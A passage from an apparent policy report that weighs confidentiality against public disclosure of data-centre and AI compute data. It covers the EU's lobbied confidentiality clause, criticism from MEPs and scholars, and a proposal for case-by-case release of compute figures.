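The companies have a reasonable case for secrecy. A rival that knew how much capacity a provider had, and how fast it was growing, might guess when the provider would launch a new model or how urgently it needed more chips. Exact locations could help thieves or saboteurs. Contracts with customers may also forbid disclosure. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026) singles out confidentiality and commercial sensitivity among the difficulties of the existing EU reporting rules.

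Confidentiality may also encourage companies to report. The EU's 2024 regulation requires the Commission to keep each site's data confidential, and the Uptime Institute (2025) reports that the Commission repeated this assurance in an email in February 2025. According to Voltgrid News, the proposed American energy survey would offer similar protection, with results published only in aggregate under a confidentiality law.

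The case for making data public is strongest for effects on people outside the company, such as demand for electricity and water. In a request for access to the EU's data, Papaevangelou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argued that public oversight of these figures was essential for judging whether the energy-efficiency law was meeting its aims. Publication can also expose bad data. The gaps in the Dutch reports were discovered because the Netherlands published more openly than any other member state.

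The origin of the EU's confidentiality clause has sharpened the dispute. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, lobbied for the clause. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch found that it closely matched Microsoft's proposed wording. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* adds that the clause blocks disclosure even when someone requests the data under EU transparency law or the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information.

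Thirty-five members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to scrap the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). Microsoft said it supports greater transparency and is taking steps towards it while protecting confidential business information (Irish Examiner, *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*).

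The legal scholar Kristina Irion objects to the "sweeping presumption of confidentiality" and argues in IViR's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to keep datacentre emissions secret* that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. That approach would suit compute reports too. A national total that passes the p% rule should be public, while customer names and the exact locations of chips should usually stay secret. A company's total capacity is harder to judge, because outsiders already publish estimates and some companies disclose part of it to investors. A government could release that figure after two years unless the company shows what harm the release would still cause.
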